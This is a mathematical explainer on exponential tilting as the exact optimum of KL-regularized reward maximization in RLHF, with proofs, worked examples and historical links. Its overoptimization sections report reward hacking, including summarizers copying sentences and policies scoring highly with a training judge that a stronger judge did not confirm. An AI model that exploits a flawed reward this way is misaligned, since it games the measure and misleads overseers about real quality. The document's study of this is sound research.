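# Exponential tilting models of KL-regularized reward maximization

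## What a KL penalty does when the reward is an imperfect proxy

KL-regularized reward maximization changes a probability distribution to raise the average score of its samples, with a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting distribution. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. The exact solution multiplies each outcome's starting probability by the exponential of its score divided by the penalty coefficient, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) lists other names for the result, including the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution in statistical physics and the softmax policy in reinforcement learning. In RLHF the score is only an estimate of what people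 want, and the exact solution offers a way to calculate how real quality changes as a model moves toward higher scores.

### Policies and rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that answer, so for a fixed prompt the model defines a probability distribution over possible answers. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy, written π(y|x) for answer y to prompt x. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used this setup to train a version of GPT-2 on human preferences. The policy before optimization is the base policy, π0. It may be a raw pretrained model, but often developers have already trained it to imitate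 good example answers.

The reward comes from comparisons, because people find it hard to put consistent numbers on single answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labelers pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and asked which was better. Their reward model is a language model that outputs a score r(x, y), and the training loss for each pair is −ln σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ is the logistic function. Minimizing this loss makes the difference between two scores an estimate of the log odds that a human prefers the first summary to the second. If one summary scores a point higher than another, the model predicts a 73% chance that a human prefers it, and a two-point difference gives 88%. The loss depends only on differences, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary, and researchers commonly shift the scores so that the base policy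 averages zero.

A reward model only partly matches human preferences. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved a summary. When an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of two reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Optimizing that score will push toward summaries longer than people want.

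The proxy reward, r, is the score that training optimizes, here the reward model's output. The gold reward, g, is the score that represents what the developers really want. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy as the sum of true utility and an error term. Nobody observes g in deployment. Experimenters who want to plot it must choose a measurable substitute, such as fresh human votes, a much larger reward model, or a stronger language model acting as judge, and the substitute has errors of its own. For example, the summarization policy of Ziegler and colleagues beat human-written reference summaries in 96% of the Reddit comparisons, mostly by copying whole sentences from the post. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

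### KL divergence and the penalized objective

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the optimized policy π has moved from the base policy:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ_y π(y) · ln( π(y) / π0(y) )

The KL divergence of π from π0 is the average of ln(π(y)/π0(y)) over answers y drawn from π, measured in nats. Suppose the base policy π0 gives answer A half of the time and answer B the other half, and the optimized policy π gives A 90% of the time. Then KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. A policy that always gives A has a KL divergence of ln 2 = 0.693 nats from π0, the maximum in this example.

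More generally, a policy that always gives one particular answer y has a KL divergence of ln(1/π0(y)) from the base policy. This is 6.9 nats if the answer has a base probability of one in a thousand, and infinite if the base policy never gives it. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them in the 90% case gives 0.511 nats instead of 0.368. In the order used for RLHF, the divergence increases a lot when the new policy favors answers that were rare under the base policy, but only a little when it drops rare answers. Ziegler and colleagues aimed at 6 nats in one task and 10 in another. A policy that always gives an answer with a base probability of about one in 22,000 has a divergence of 10 nats.

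The penalized objective puts reward and divergence together:

maximize over π:  E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π0)

Here E_π[r] is the average proxy reward of answers drawn from π, and β > 0 is the reward subtracted per nat of divergence. For a fixed β, each prompt can be optimized separately, so we can consider one prompt at a time and drop x from the notation. In the example above, let A earn a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and set β = 0.5. The base policy has an objective value of 0.5. Always giving A has a value of 1 − 0.347 = 0.653. The best policy gives A 88% of the time and has a value of 0.717. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives A more than 99.99% of the time.

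Real training can only approximate this. The sum over answers has too many terms to compute, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) points out, so trainers estimate the divergence from sampled answers. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio is a sum over tokens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the reward model scores the whole answer at the end and the penalty is added at each token.

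The coefficient β need not stay constant. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted it during training to hold the KL near a target, raising or lowering it by at most 2% per update. Others replace the penalty with a limit. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) maximize expected proxy reward subject to a limit on the average KL. For present purposes, the limit and the penalty have much the same effect, since relaxing either one moves the policy further from π0.

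### Why practitioners add the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, favouring policies that keep some randomness in their answers. It also keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, it was part of the task definition, because labelers judged only whether a continuation was, say, positive, and the researchers relied on closeness to the base model for coherence and topicality. Stiennon and colleagues repeated the first two reasons, arguing that the penalty discourages collapse to a single mode and keeps the policy near the kind of outputs the reward model was trained on.

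Kwa and colleagues treat the second argument as the main one, and the case for the penalty as a safeguard does rest on it. The reward model was trained on answers that resemble the base policy's, so its errors should be small near π0, and a policy that stays near π0 should gain gold reward when it gains proxy reward. This assumes that the large errors lie away from π0. The definition of KL doesn't involve the gold reward, and a small divergence guarantees small errors only if the base policy doesn't already sometimes give bad answers that the reward model scores highly.

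### Overoptimization

The problem is usually plotted with KL from the base policy on the horizontal axis, often on a square-root scale, and reward on the vertical axis. The proxy and gold curves start from the same point at zero KL. The proxy curve keeps rising, while the gold curve rises more slowly, peaks and then falls. Overoptimization is the stretch beyond the peak, where proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) plotted these curves for reward models of many sizes, using a large reward model in place of human labelers to supply the gold reward, and fitted formulas to them.

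In an earlier experiment, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different values of β against an early reward model, and asked human labelers to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. The summaries improved under light optimization, but under heavier optimization human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the predictions were anti-correlated with human preference. The researchers published samples from a policy at a KL of 250, which they described as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though still faithful to the rough gist of the post.

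The same shape appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold measure, and Gao and colleagues' formula also fit those results. However, Aouad and colleagues say gold reward can either plateau or degrade beyond a certain budget, and much of the theory concerns which to expect.

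The evidence so far does not favour the idea that a well-chosen penalty both avoids the fall and yields a better policy than early stopping. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained policies from Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built from Qwen3-14B, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, then graded the policies. All of them showed similar reward hacking, earning high marks from the training judge that the stronger judge did not confirm. The experiment used only one training judge, and a penalty weight above 0.1 might have reduced the hacking. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that the penalty affected gold reward much as early stopping would, though this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters.

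In the exact solution, for a given base policy and proxy reward, varying β moves the optimal policy along a single path. The smaller β is, the farther the optimal policy moves from the base policy. If gold reward peaks somewhere along this path, the best β is the one that gives the policy at the peak. Changing β can't raise the peak, because its height depends on the proxy and the base policy.

### Can the curves be calculated?

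Gao and colleagues chose their formulas for the gold curve by testing candidates against data. They could not find a satisfactory fit for the proxy curve and left it to later work. A fitted formula describes the fall in gold reward in these runs, but it doesn't show which property of the reward model caused the fall or whether another reward model would behave the same way.

The exact solution suggests calculating the proxy and gold reward curves instead of measuring them. The tilted policy reweights each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's proxy score. The distribution of proxy scores under the base policy should therefore be enough to compute the expected proxy reward and the KL for every β, without training anything. The gold curve also requires the average gold reward of the base policy's answers at each proxy score. The questions are then whether this calculation works for both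 curves, and which score distributions produce a gold curve that turns down.

Part of this calculation dates from the start of the method. Ziegler and colleagues tested their training on a mock task where the reward was a known function, a classifier's log odds that a text is a positive review. For each β, they sampled many continuations from the base model and reweighted them by exp(r/β) to estimate the highest reward attainable at the corresponding KL. They then plotted the trained policies against the resulting curve.

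### Notation

β is the coefficient of the KL penalty in the objective above, λ = 1/β, and D is short for KL(π‖π0). The tilted policy πλ is proportional to π0 · exp(λr), so λ = 0 gives the base policy, and λ grows as the penalty relaxes. Both β and λ depend on the scale of the reward, because doubling every score and doubling β leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Values of β from different studies are therefore comparable only if the reward scales match.

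Papers use β differently, and the most common difference reverses its meaning. Kwa and colleagues and Dymetman use β for the penalty coefficient, as here. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses it for the inverse temperature, which is λ in this notation, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) does the equivalent by writing the penalty as (1/β)·KL. Aouad and colleagues also use this inverse convention when they tilt, but elsewhere in the same paper β is the noise in human comparisons. Under the inverse convention, a result stated for β = 10 corresponds to β = 0.1 here, and "large β" means a weak penalty. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses η for the penalty coefficient. Gao and colleagues use β for a fitted constant that governs how fast the gold curve bends down.

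### What the model idealizes

Aouad and colleagues call exponential tilting "an idealized form" of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. The most important idealization is that the optimizer reaches the exact maximum, which actual training does not. In a mock task, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between trained policies and the estimated optimum after two million training samples, the number they used in their main experiments, although longer training largely closed it. Runs with the same β but different random seeds also sometimes ended at quite different KL values, whereas an exact optimizer would always reach the same KL for a given β.

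Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments with no KL penalty. The exact optimum for β = 0 is a policy that gives only top-scoring answers, so their curves show the progress of an unfinished optimization, not a sequence of optima. When they added a penalty, training reached a higher proxy reward at the same KL, so some of the KL in the unpenalized runs came from changes that did not raise the proxy reward. A calculated proxy curve is therefore an upper limit on the proxy reward that training can reach at a given KL. The calculated gold curve is not an upper limit, since a trained policy that misses the optimum for r may do better or worse on g.

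The model also assumes that the score distribution is known. Samples from the base policy give a good estimate of the bulk of that distribution but a poor one of its upper end, where a weak penalty puts most of the weight. Ziegler and colleagues could not feasibly draw enough samples to estimate the optimum at large KL. Extending the estimate requires assuming a shape for the distribution beyond the highest sampled scores, and the assumed shape then determines the curve.

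The KL-penalized objective has a maximum only if the average of exp(r/β) under the base policy is finite, a condition given by Dymetman. This always holds when the number of possible answers is finite or the reward has an upper bound, so every language model with a maximum answer length satisfies it. It can fail when a theorist models real scores with a smooth distribution that has no upper bound. A policy can then raise the penalized objective without limit, whatever it does to the gold reward.

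## Why the optimal policy is the base policy reweighted by exp(reward/β)

The exact solution takes a few lines of algebra to prove. As before, fix one prompt and let λ = 1/β. Two definitions are needed:

K(λ) = ln E_π0[exp(λr)]

πλ(y) = π0(y) · exp(λr(y)) / exp(K(λ))

K(λ), the cumulant generating function of the proxy score, is the logarithm of the average of exp(λr) under the base policy. The tilted policy πλ multiplies each base policy probability by exp(λr) and divides by exp(K(λ)) so that the probabilities sum to one. The claim is that πλ scores higher on the penalized objective than every other policy.

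### The proof

Take any other policy q with a finite average reward and a finite KL from π0. (A policy with infinite KL loses automatically.) From the definition of πλ, every answer y satisfies

ln(q(y)/πλ(y)) = ln(q(y)/π0(y)) − λr(y) + K(λ)

Now average both sides over answers drawn from q. The two log ratios become KL divergences:

KL(q‖πλ) = KL(q‖π0) − λE_q[r] + K(λ)

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

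E_q[r] − β · KL(q‖π0) = βK(1/β) − β · KL(q‖πλ)

The left side is the penalized objective for q. On the right side, q appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the objective is at most βK(1/β), only πλ reaches this maximum, and any other policy falls short by exactly β times its KL divergence from πλ.

KL is never negative because ln u ≤ u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = πλ(y)/q(y) and averaging over q shows that −KL(q‖πλ) is at most the total probability πλ gives to the answers q can produce, minus one, and that total can't exceed one.

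Dymetman starts from a slightly more general identity, which compares q with two tilted policies at once:

KL(q‖πλ₂) − KL(q‖πλ₁) = K(λ₂) − K(λ₁) + (λ₁ − λ₂) · E_q[r]

Setting λ₁ = 0 turns πλ₁ into the base policy and gives the result above. The derivation uses no calculus or Lagrange multipliers, and it also proves that the optimum is unique.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies essentially the same proof to an agent's whole trajectory of steps. This extension needs some care when the environment is random, because tilting whole trajectories would also reweight the environment's responses. For example, an agent can choose its search queries but not what the search engine returns.

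### An example with three answers

Suppose the base policy gives answer A with probability 0.70, B with 0.25 and C with 0.05, and their proxy scores are 0, 1 and 2. At λ = 1 the weights are 0.70, 0.25e = 0.680 and 0.05e² = 0.369. They add up to 1.749, and dividing by that total gives 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211. The same calculation for other values of λ gives this table:

| λ | β | A (score 0) | B (score 1) | C (score 2) |
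|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 |

As λ increases, B's probability rises and then falls. An answer's probability grows with λ while its score is above the tilted policy's average, and shrinks once the average exceeds it. The average reaches B's score of 1 at λ ≈ 1.32, where B's probability peaks at about 0.40.

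We can check the shortfall formula at β = 1, where the maximum objective is K(1) = ln 1.749 = 0.559. The base policy has an average reward of 0.35 and no KL penalty, so its objective is 0.209 below the maximum, which equals its KL divergence from π₁. A policy that always gives C has a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of ln 20 = 2.996, so its objective is −0.996. This is 1.555, or ln(1/0.211), below the maximum and also lower than the base policy's objective.

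For any two answers a and b, the tilt changes the odds by a factor that depends only on the difference in their scores:

πλ(a)/πλ(b) = π0(a)/π0(b) · exp(λ(r(a) − r(b)))

Two answers with equal scores therefore keep their base-policy odds no matter how weak the KL penalty is. For answers a and b with different scores, the difference between their reward-model scores estimates the log odds that a person prefers a to b. At β = 1, the optimal policy thus multiplies the base policy's odds of a over b by the predicted odds of that preference.

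Ziegler and colleagues trained on a modified reward, r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π0(y)), which gives another way to see why πλ is optimal. It penalizes each answer for its own share of the KL. Under πλ, it equals βK(1/β) for every answer, so moving a little probability from one answer to another does not improve the objective. In the example at β = 1, it is 0.559 for A, B and C.

### When the optimum exists, and its limits

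An optimal policy exists only if the base-policy average of exp(r/β) is finite. If this average is finite for one β, it is finite for every larger β, so the condition sets a lower limit on the KL penalty β. For example, if the share of base-policy answers with reward above t falls as exp(−t), the average is finite only for β > 1, and no optimal policy exists for β ≤ 1. The average is finite for every β > 0 when rewards are normally distributed, but infinite for every β when they are heavy-tailed.

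If the average of exp(reward/β) under the base policy is infinite, the objective has no maximum. If we cap every reward at some level c, the capped problem has an optimal policy, and its optimal value grows without bound as c rises. Each of these policies does at least as well on the original objective, because removing the cap never lowers its reward and doesn't change its KL penalty.

In an edge case, the average of exp(r/β) is finite but the tilted policy's average reward is not. This happens at λ = 1 if the density of scores t above 1 is proportional to exp(−t)/t², because the tilted density is then proportional to 1/t², which has an infinite mean. Policies can get arbitrarily close to the value K(1), but none reaches it.

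As β goes to infinity, the weights exp(r/β) all approach 1 and πλ approaches the base policy. The maximum objective, βK(1/β), approaches the base policy's average reward. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* also uses this limit to define the λ = 0 case.

At the other extreme, as β goes to 0, the total probability of the answers with the highest score goes to 1. If several answers tie for the highest score, they keep their base-policy proportions, because even a small penalty favors the mixture closest to the base policy. At β = 0 there is no penalty, and any mixture of the tied answers is optimal. In the example, the limit is a policy that always gives C. If the scores have no maximum, as with a normal distribution, the tilted policy keeps shifting to higher scores and does not converge.

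### A fixed KL budget instead of a penalty

A limit D on the KL leads to the same policies as the penalty. Let πλ be the tilted policy whose KL from the base policy is exactly D, and let q be any policy within the budget. Because πλ maximizes the penalized objective,

E_q[r] ≤ E_πλ[r] − β · (D − KL(q‖π0))

The term in brackets is zero or positive, so q cannot earn more than πλ. The inequality is strict unless q is πλ itself.

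The converse holds when there are finitely many answers. As λ grows, the KL of πλ rises continuously from zero towards ln(1/p), where p is the base policy's total probability of giving a top-scoring answer. Every budget below ln(1/p) therefore equals the KL of πλ for some λ. In the example this limit is ln 20, about 3 nats. A larger budget doesn't change the optimal policy, which already always answers C.

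The same argument works for a target reward instead of a KL budget. If q and πλ have the same average reward, Dymetman's identity gives

KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖πλ) + KL(πλ‖π0)

so πλ is the policy with the least KL at that reward. In the example, π₁ earns an average of 0.811 at a cost of 0.25 nats. A policy that never gives B and gives C 40.6% of the time earns the same average, but it costs 0.75 nats, three times as much.

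Aouad and colleagues limit the average KL divergence across prompts, so the optimal policy uses the same β for every prompt. Prompts where the base policy's scores vary more contribute more to that average. If each prompt has its own limit, each needs its own β.

### From insurance to language models

The exponential form predates machine learning. In physics, the Boltzmann distribution weights each state of a system by exp(−energy/temperature), so reward corresponds to negative energy and β to temperature. By the Gibbs variational principle, the Boltzmann distribution has the lowest free energy of all distributions over states, where free energy is average energy minus temperature times entropy. The optimality result for the policy has the same form, with the KL divergence from the base policy in place of negative entropy.

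In 1932, the Swedish actuary Fredrik Esscher applied the same operation to insurance risk. His transform multiplies a density f(x) by exp(hx) and renormalizes. Actuaries later used it to set premiums, charging the average claim under the tilted distribution. This exceeds the plain average because large claims get more weight. Statisticians later used tilting to simulate rare events, sampling from a tilted distribution in which those events are common and then correcting for the tilt.

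Control theorists reached the same form from a different problem. In *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005), Kappen studied noisy systems in which the cost of steering grows with the square of the control. The lowest expected cost from a given state is −β times the logarithm of an average over uncontrolled paths, each weighted by exp(−cost/β), where the noise determines β. In his example, a drunken spider can go home over a narrow bridge or around a lake. The bridge is the better route if the spider is sober, but walking around the lake is better if it sways enough. Kappen did not write the steering cost as a KL divergence. According to *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), Theodorou and Todorov made that connection in 2012.

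*Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2007) uses the KL directly as the control cost. A system moves randomly between states with known probabilities. A controller can change these probabilities freely, but at each step it incurs a cost equal to the KL between the new and the original ones. Using Lagrange multipliers, Todorov showed that the best probability of moving from state i to state j is the original probability times exp(−v(j)), renormalized, where v(j) is the lowest expected future cost from j. He also used the weak-penalty limit to find shortest paths. With a cost of 50 for every step outside the destination, which is much larger than the control cost, his method recovered the exact shortest paths on a small grid.

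Todorov's setting is close to that of a language model, which also moves step by step from one state (the text so far) to the next. Let Z(s) be the average of exp(λr) over the base policy's completions of the text s. The tilted policy's probability for the next token t is

πλ(t|s) = π0(t|s) · Z(st)/Z(s)

where st is the text with t added. The right next-token probability therefore depends on how every possible continuation would score, which is why sampling from πλ is hard even though its formula is simple.

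Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, consider the case where the reward is the base model's own log-probability for the answer. The tilted policy is then proportional to π0(y)^(1 + λ). They prove that raising each token's probability to that power separately, as lowering the sampling temperature does, generally gives a different distribution, with too much weight on tokens whose continuations are spread over many possibilities.

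*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied KL control to fine-tuning pretrained sequence models, including models of melodies and of molecules written as text strings. One of its methods added the pretrained model's log-probability to the reward scaled by 1/β. This favors answers that are likely under the base model but omits the KL's entropy term, which rewards randomness, so the optimal policy is deterministic. In the three-answer example, it would always give A at β = 1 and always C at β = 0.5, the most likely answers under the tilted policy at those values. With the full KL, the optimal policy gives all three answers nonzero probability.

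### The penalty as Bayesian inference

By 2022 the KL penalty was standard in RLHF, but few people understood the motivation for it, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). They treat the base policy as a prior over answers and exp(r/β) as the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the tilted policy is then the posterior, and training with the penalty approximates it. For example, if r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the tilted policy is exactly the base policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A strict rule such as "never curse" removes the answers that break it and scales up the rest.

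Korbak and colleagues concluded from this that choosing the target distribution and training a model to match it are separate problems, and that either can fail without the other. A trained policy may do badly because the reward is wrong, in which case πλ itself is bad, or because training stopped far from πλ. The shortfall formula measures only the distance from πλ.

In the Bayesian reading, β sets how strongly the policy updates on the reward as evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update on the evidence and a vanishing penalty as treating the evidence as absolute truth. Tilting twice with β = 1 gives the same policy as tilting once with β = 0.5, so a penalty of β = 0.1 counts the same score ten times. That would be sound if ten independent judges had agreed on the score, but when the score comes from a single reward model, the tilt also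 multiplies the model's errors. Korbak and colleagues admitted that the Bayesian reading offered little guidance on choices such as which β to use.

They also argued that the standard objective, without the penalty, is wrong for language models because its optimal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answers. Even with a perfect reward, they wrote, nobody would want a model that produces only the single best text. They conceded that only the best output might matter in translation or summarization, but said that a full distribution still lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor.

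Other alignment researchers disputed this when the paper came out. They argued that a good action isn't random, so a model should usually converge on the output that looks best given what it knows. If users want ten different attempts at a problem, the reward can ask for attempts that differ from the earlier ones, and keeping the model close to web text is an odd way to get that variety. One of them still wanted the penalty, but for exploration and to keep the policy from changing faster than the reward model could follow. Korbak replied that it depends on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. The proof identifies the policy that maximizes the penalized objective, but it doesn't show that this is the right objective. The objection seems strong to me for a model that solves problems with checkable answers, and weaker where the reward can't be trusted at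 its maximum.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, offer a different justification, one that bears directly on imperfect rewards. They treat the penalty as insurance against an opponent who may alter the reward within limits, and the guarantee follows from the identity proved above. Applying that identity to the proxy's error, r − g, in place of r gives, for any policy q,

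E_q[g] ≥ E_q[r] − β · KL(q‖π0) − β ln E_π0[exp((r − g)/β)]

The first two terms on the right are the penalized objective, which training can estimate. The last term depends only on the errors the reward model makes on the base policy's answers. If this term is small, a policy with a high penalized objective must also have a high gold reward. Because of the exponential, a few base-policy answers with very large errors can make the term large or infinite, which makes the guarantee useless.

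## Expected reward and KL as functions of β

The last section proved that the maximum of the penalized objective is βK(1/β). K also determines the two quantities on the axes of an overoptimization plot. With λ = 1/β, the optimal policy's expected proxy reward is the first derivative K′(λ), and its KL can be computed from K(λ) and K′(λ). K therefore determines both quantities along the whole path that the optimal policy takes as the penalty relaxes.

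### Reward and KL from one function

K(λ) is the logarithm of the sum of π0(y) · exp(λr(y)) over all answers. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of what is inside it, divided by what is inside it:

K'(λ) = Σ_y π0(y) · r(y) · exp(λr(y)) / Σ_y π0(y) · exp(λr(y))

Each score r(y) on the right has a weight of π0(y) · exp(λr(y)) divided by the sum of all such terms, which is the tilted probability πλ(y). So K' is the average score under the tilted policy:

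E_πλ[r] = K'(λ)

For the KL, the definition of the tilted policy gives ln(πλ(y)/π0(y)) = λr(y) − K(λ) for every answer. Averaging over answers drawn from πλ gives

D = KL(πλ‖π0) = λK'(λ) − K(λ)

Differentiating K' once more gives the average squared score minus the square of the average score, which is the variance of the scores under πλ. The expected reward therefore rises with λ at a rate equal to that variance. The product rule gives the rate for the KL:

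dE_πλ[r]/dλ = K''(λ) = Var_πλ(r)

dD/dλ = K'(λ) + λK''(λ) − K'(λ) = λ · Var_πλ(r)

These formulas hold for every λ inside the range where the base-policy average of exp(λr) is finite. For the three-answer example, with base probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and scores 0, 1 and 2, they give:

| λ | β | K(λ) | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0 | 0.350 | 0 | 0.328 |
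| 1 | 1 | 0.559 | 0.811 | 0.252 | 0.576 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.663 | 1.385 | 1.106 | 0.502 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 5.096 | 1.908 | 2.535 | 0.092 |

Computing the KL directly from the tilted probabilities at λ = 1 also gives 0.252 nats. The variance first rises, because a moderate tilt spreads probability more evenly over the three answers, and then falls as the policy concentrates on C. The expected reward therefore rises faster and faster with λ at first, then levels off.

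The KL never falls as λ rises, because its derivative is λ times a variance, so adjusting β, as Ziegler and colleagues did, can hold the KL at a target. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves the same two formulas for policies that choose actions in control tasks. Its algorithm adjusts the penalty during training to keep the KL within a budget. The algorithm succeeded in 68% of attempts across 50 benchmark tasks, against 46% for the strongest earlier method, but this comparison tested the whole algorithm, not the adjustment alone.

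Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, write the gain in expected reward another way. The KL in the opposite order, from the base policy to the tilted one, is KL(π0‖πλ) = K(λ) − λE_π0[r]. Adding it to D cancels K(λ) and leaves λ times the reward gain, so

E_πλ[r] − E_π0[r] = β · (KL(πλ‖π0) + KL(π0‖πλ))

In the example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.252 and 0.209, and their sum is the gain of 0.461.

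### The slope of the curve is β

Dividing the rate for the reward by the rate for the KL gives the slope of expected reward against KL. The variance cancels, provided that it isn't zero:

dE_πλ[r]/dD = Var / (λ · Var) = 1/λ = β

The penalty coefficient β is the slope of expected reward plotted against the KL divergence D. If β is 0.1, the exact optimizer stops where expected reward is rising by 0.1 points per nat. A smaller β puts the optimum further along, where the curve is flatter. Since D rises as β falls, the slope decreases as D grows, so the curve is concave whatever the distribution of scores.

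In the table, the first 0.252 nats of KL raise the expected reward by 0.461. The next 0.854 nats raise it by 0.574, an average of 0.672 per nat. This average lies between the β values at the two ends of that interval, 1 and 0.5. The next 1.429 nats raise the expected reward by 0.523.

This gives a check on real training runs. Suppose someone trains two policies on the same reward with β = 0.1 and β = 0.05 and plots their expected reward against KL. If both runs reached their optimum, the line joining the two points has a slope between 0.05 and 0.1. A slope well outside that range means that at least one run did not reach its optimum or that the estimates of reward or KL are inaccurate.

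### Why no policy lies above the curve

Because no policy's penalized objective exceeds βK(1/β), each β gives a straight line on the plot of reward against KL:

E_q[r] ≤ β · KL(q‖π0) + βK(1/β)

Every policy lies on or below this line, and the line touches the curve at the tilted policy for that β. In the example, the line for β = 1 is 0.559 + D and the line for β = 0.5 is 0.832 + 0.5D. At a KL of 0.6 nats, the first line bounds the reward by 1.159 and the second by 1.132. The curve gives the maximum reward at each KL, which is the minimum over the lines for all β. At 0.6 nats it is about 1.09.

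The same inequality can bound the KL from below. If q has an average reward of m, then KL(q‖π0) is at least λm − K(λ) for every λ. The largest of these lower bounds is the Legendre transform of K:

K*(m) = the largest value of λm − K(λ) over λ

λm − K(λ) is largest where its derivative m − K'(λ) is zero, which is at the λ whose tilted policy has an expected reward of m. There, it equals λK'(λ) − K(λ), the KL of that tilted policy. K*(m) is therefore the smallest KL a policy can have with an expected reward of m. Dymetman proves this by showing that K lies above each of its tangent lines.

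*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) gives the counterpart of the shortfall formula for a KL budget. If a policy stays within the budget and its expected reward is within ε of the best possible, its KL divergence from the tilted policy is at most λε. In the example, a policy that stays within a budget of 0.252 nats and has an expected reward of at least 0.801 is within 0.01 nats of π₁. The guarantee is weaker when the KL penalty is weaker. At λ = 20, a policy whose expected reward is 0.1 below the best could still be 2 nats away.

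A common alternative to training is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In the three-answer example, best-of-4 earns an average of 0.945 at a KL of 0.464 nats, while the tilted policy with the same KL earns 0.994. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a similar pattern with real models on a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-N lay on or near their estimate of the limiting curve at every KL they tested, while policies trained with PPO or GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, lay well below it. So the gap between trained policies and the exact optimum seems to come largely from the training algorithms, at least on those two tasks.

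### The square-root start

For small λ, K has a series expansion whose coefficients are the cumulants of the scores under the base policy. The first cumulant is the mean μ, the second is the variance σ², and the third, κ3, is the average cubed deviation from the mean:

K(λ) = μλ + σ²λ²/2 + κ3λ³/6 + …

Putting this series into the formulas for reward and KL gives

reward gain = σ²λ + κ3λ²/2 + …

D = σ²λ²/2 + κ3λ³/3 + …

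At first the reward gain grows in proportion to λ and the KL in proportion to λ², so the gain grows as the square root of the KL. To get the next term, solve the second series for λ, which gives λ ≈ √(2D)/σ − 2κ3D/(3σ⁴), and substitute this into the first:

reward gain ≈ σ√(2D) + (κ3/(3σ²)) · D

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, proved this expansion to find how wrong a computed average, such as a customer's waiting time in a queue, could be if the true probabilities lie within a given KL of the assumed ones. The worst case is a tilted distribution, so the same expansion applies here. His proof requires that the scores aren't all equal and that the average of exp(λr) is finite for λ near zero on both sides. Under those conditions, every proxy curve starts out proportional to the square root of the KL, scaled by the standard deviation of the base policy's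 scores. The first correction depends on their skewness. A long upper tail gives a positive κ3 and bends the curve above the square root, while a long lower tail bends it below.

In the example, σ = 0.572 and κ3 = 0.263:

| KL (nats) | Actual gain | σ√(2D) | With the κ3 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.052 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.199 |
| 0.252 | 0.461 | 0.406 | 0.474 |
| 1.106 | 1.035 | 0.851 | 1.147 |

The two-term formula is accurate at a KL of 0.05 nats but 11% too high at 1.1 nats. The ratio of the second term to the first is the skewness, κ3/σ³, times √D/4.24. With a modest skewness of 0.5 and a KL of 6 nats, the lower of Ziegler and colleagues' two targets, the second term is 29% of the first, and later terms in the expansion may matter too.

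The expansion therefore can't explain a square-root curve that continues for several nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) cites several experiments in which the reward gain grew roughly as √D. If the policies were near the optimum, a square-root fit over several nats is evidence about the distribution of scores, since the square root is exact when scores are normally distributed.

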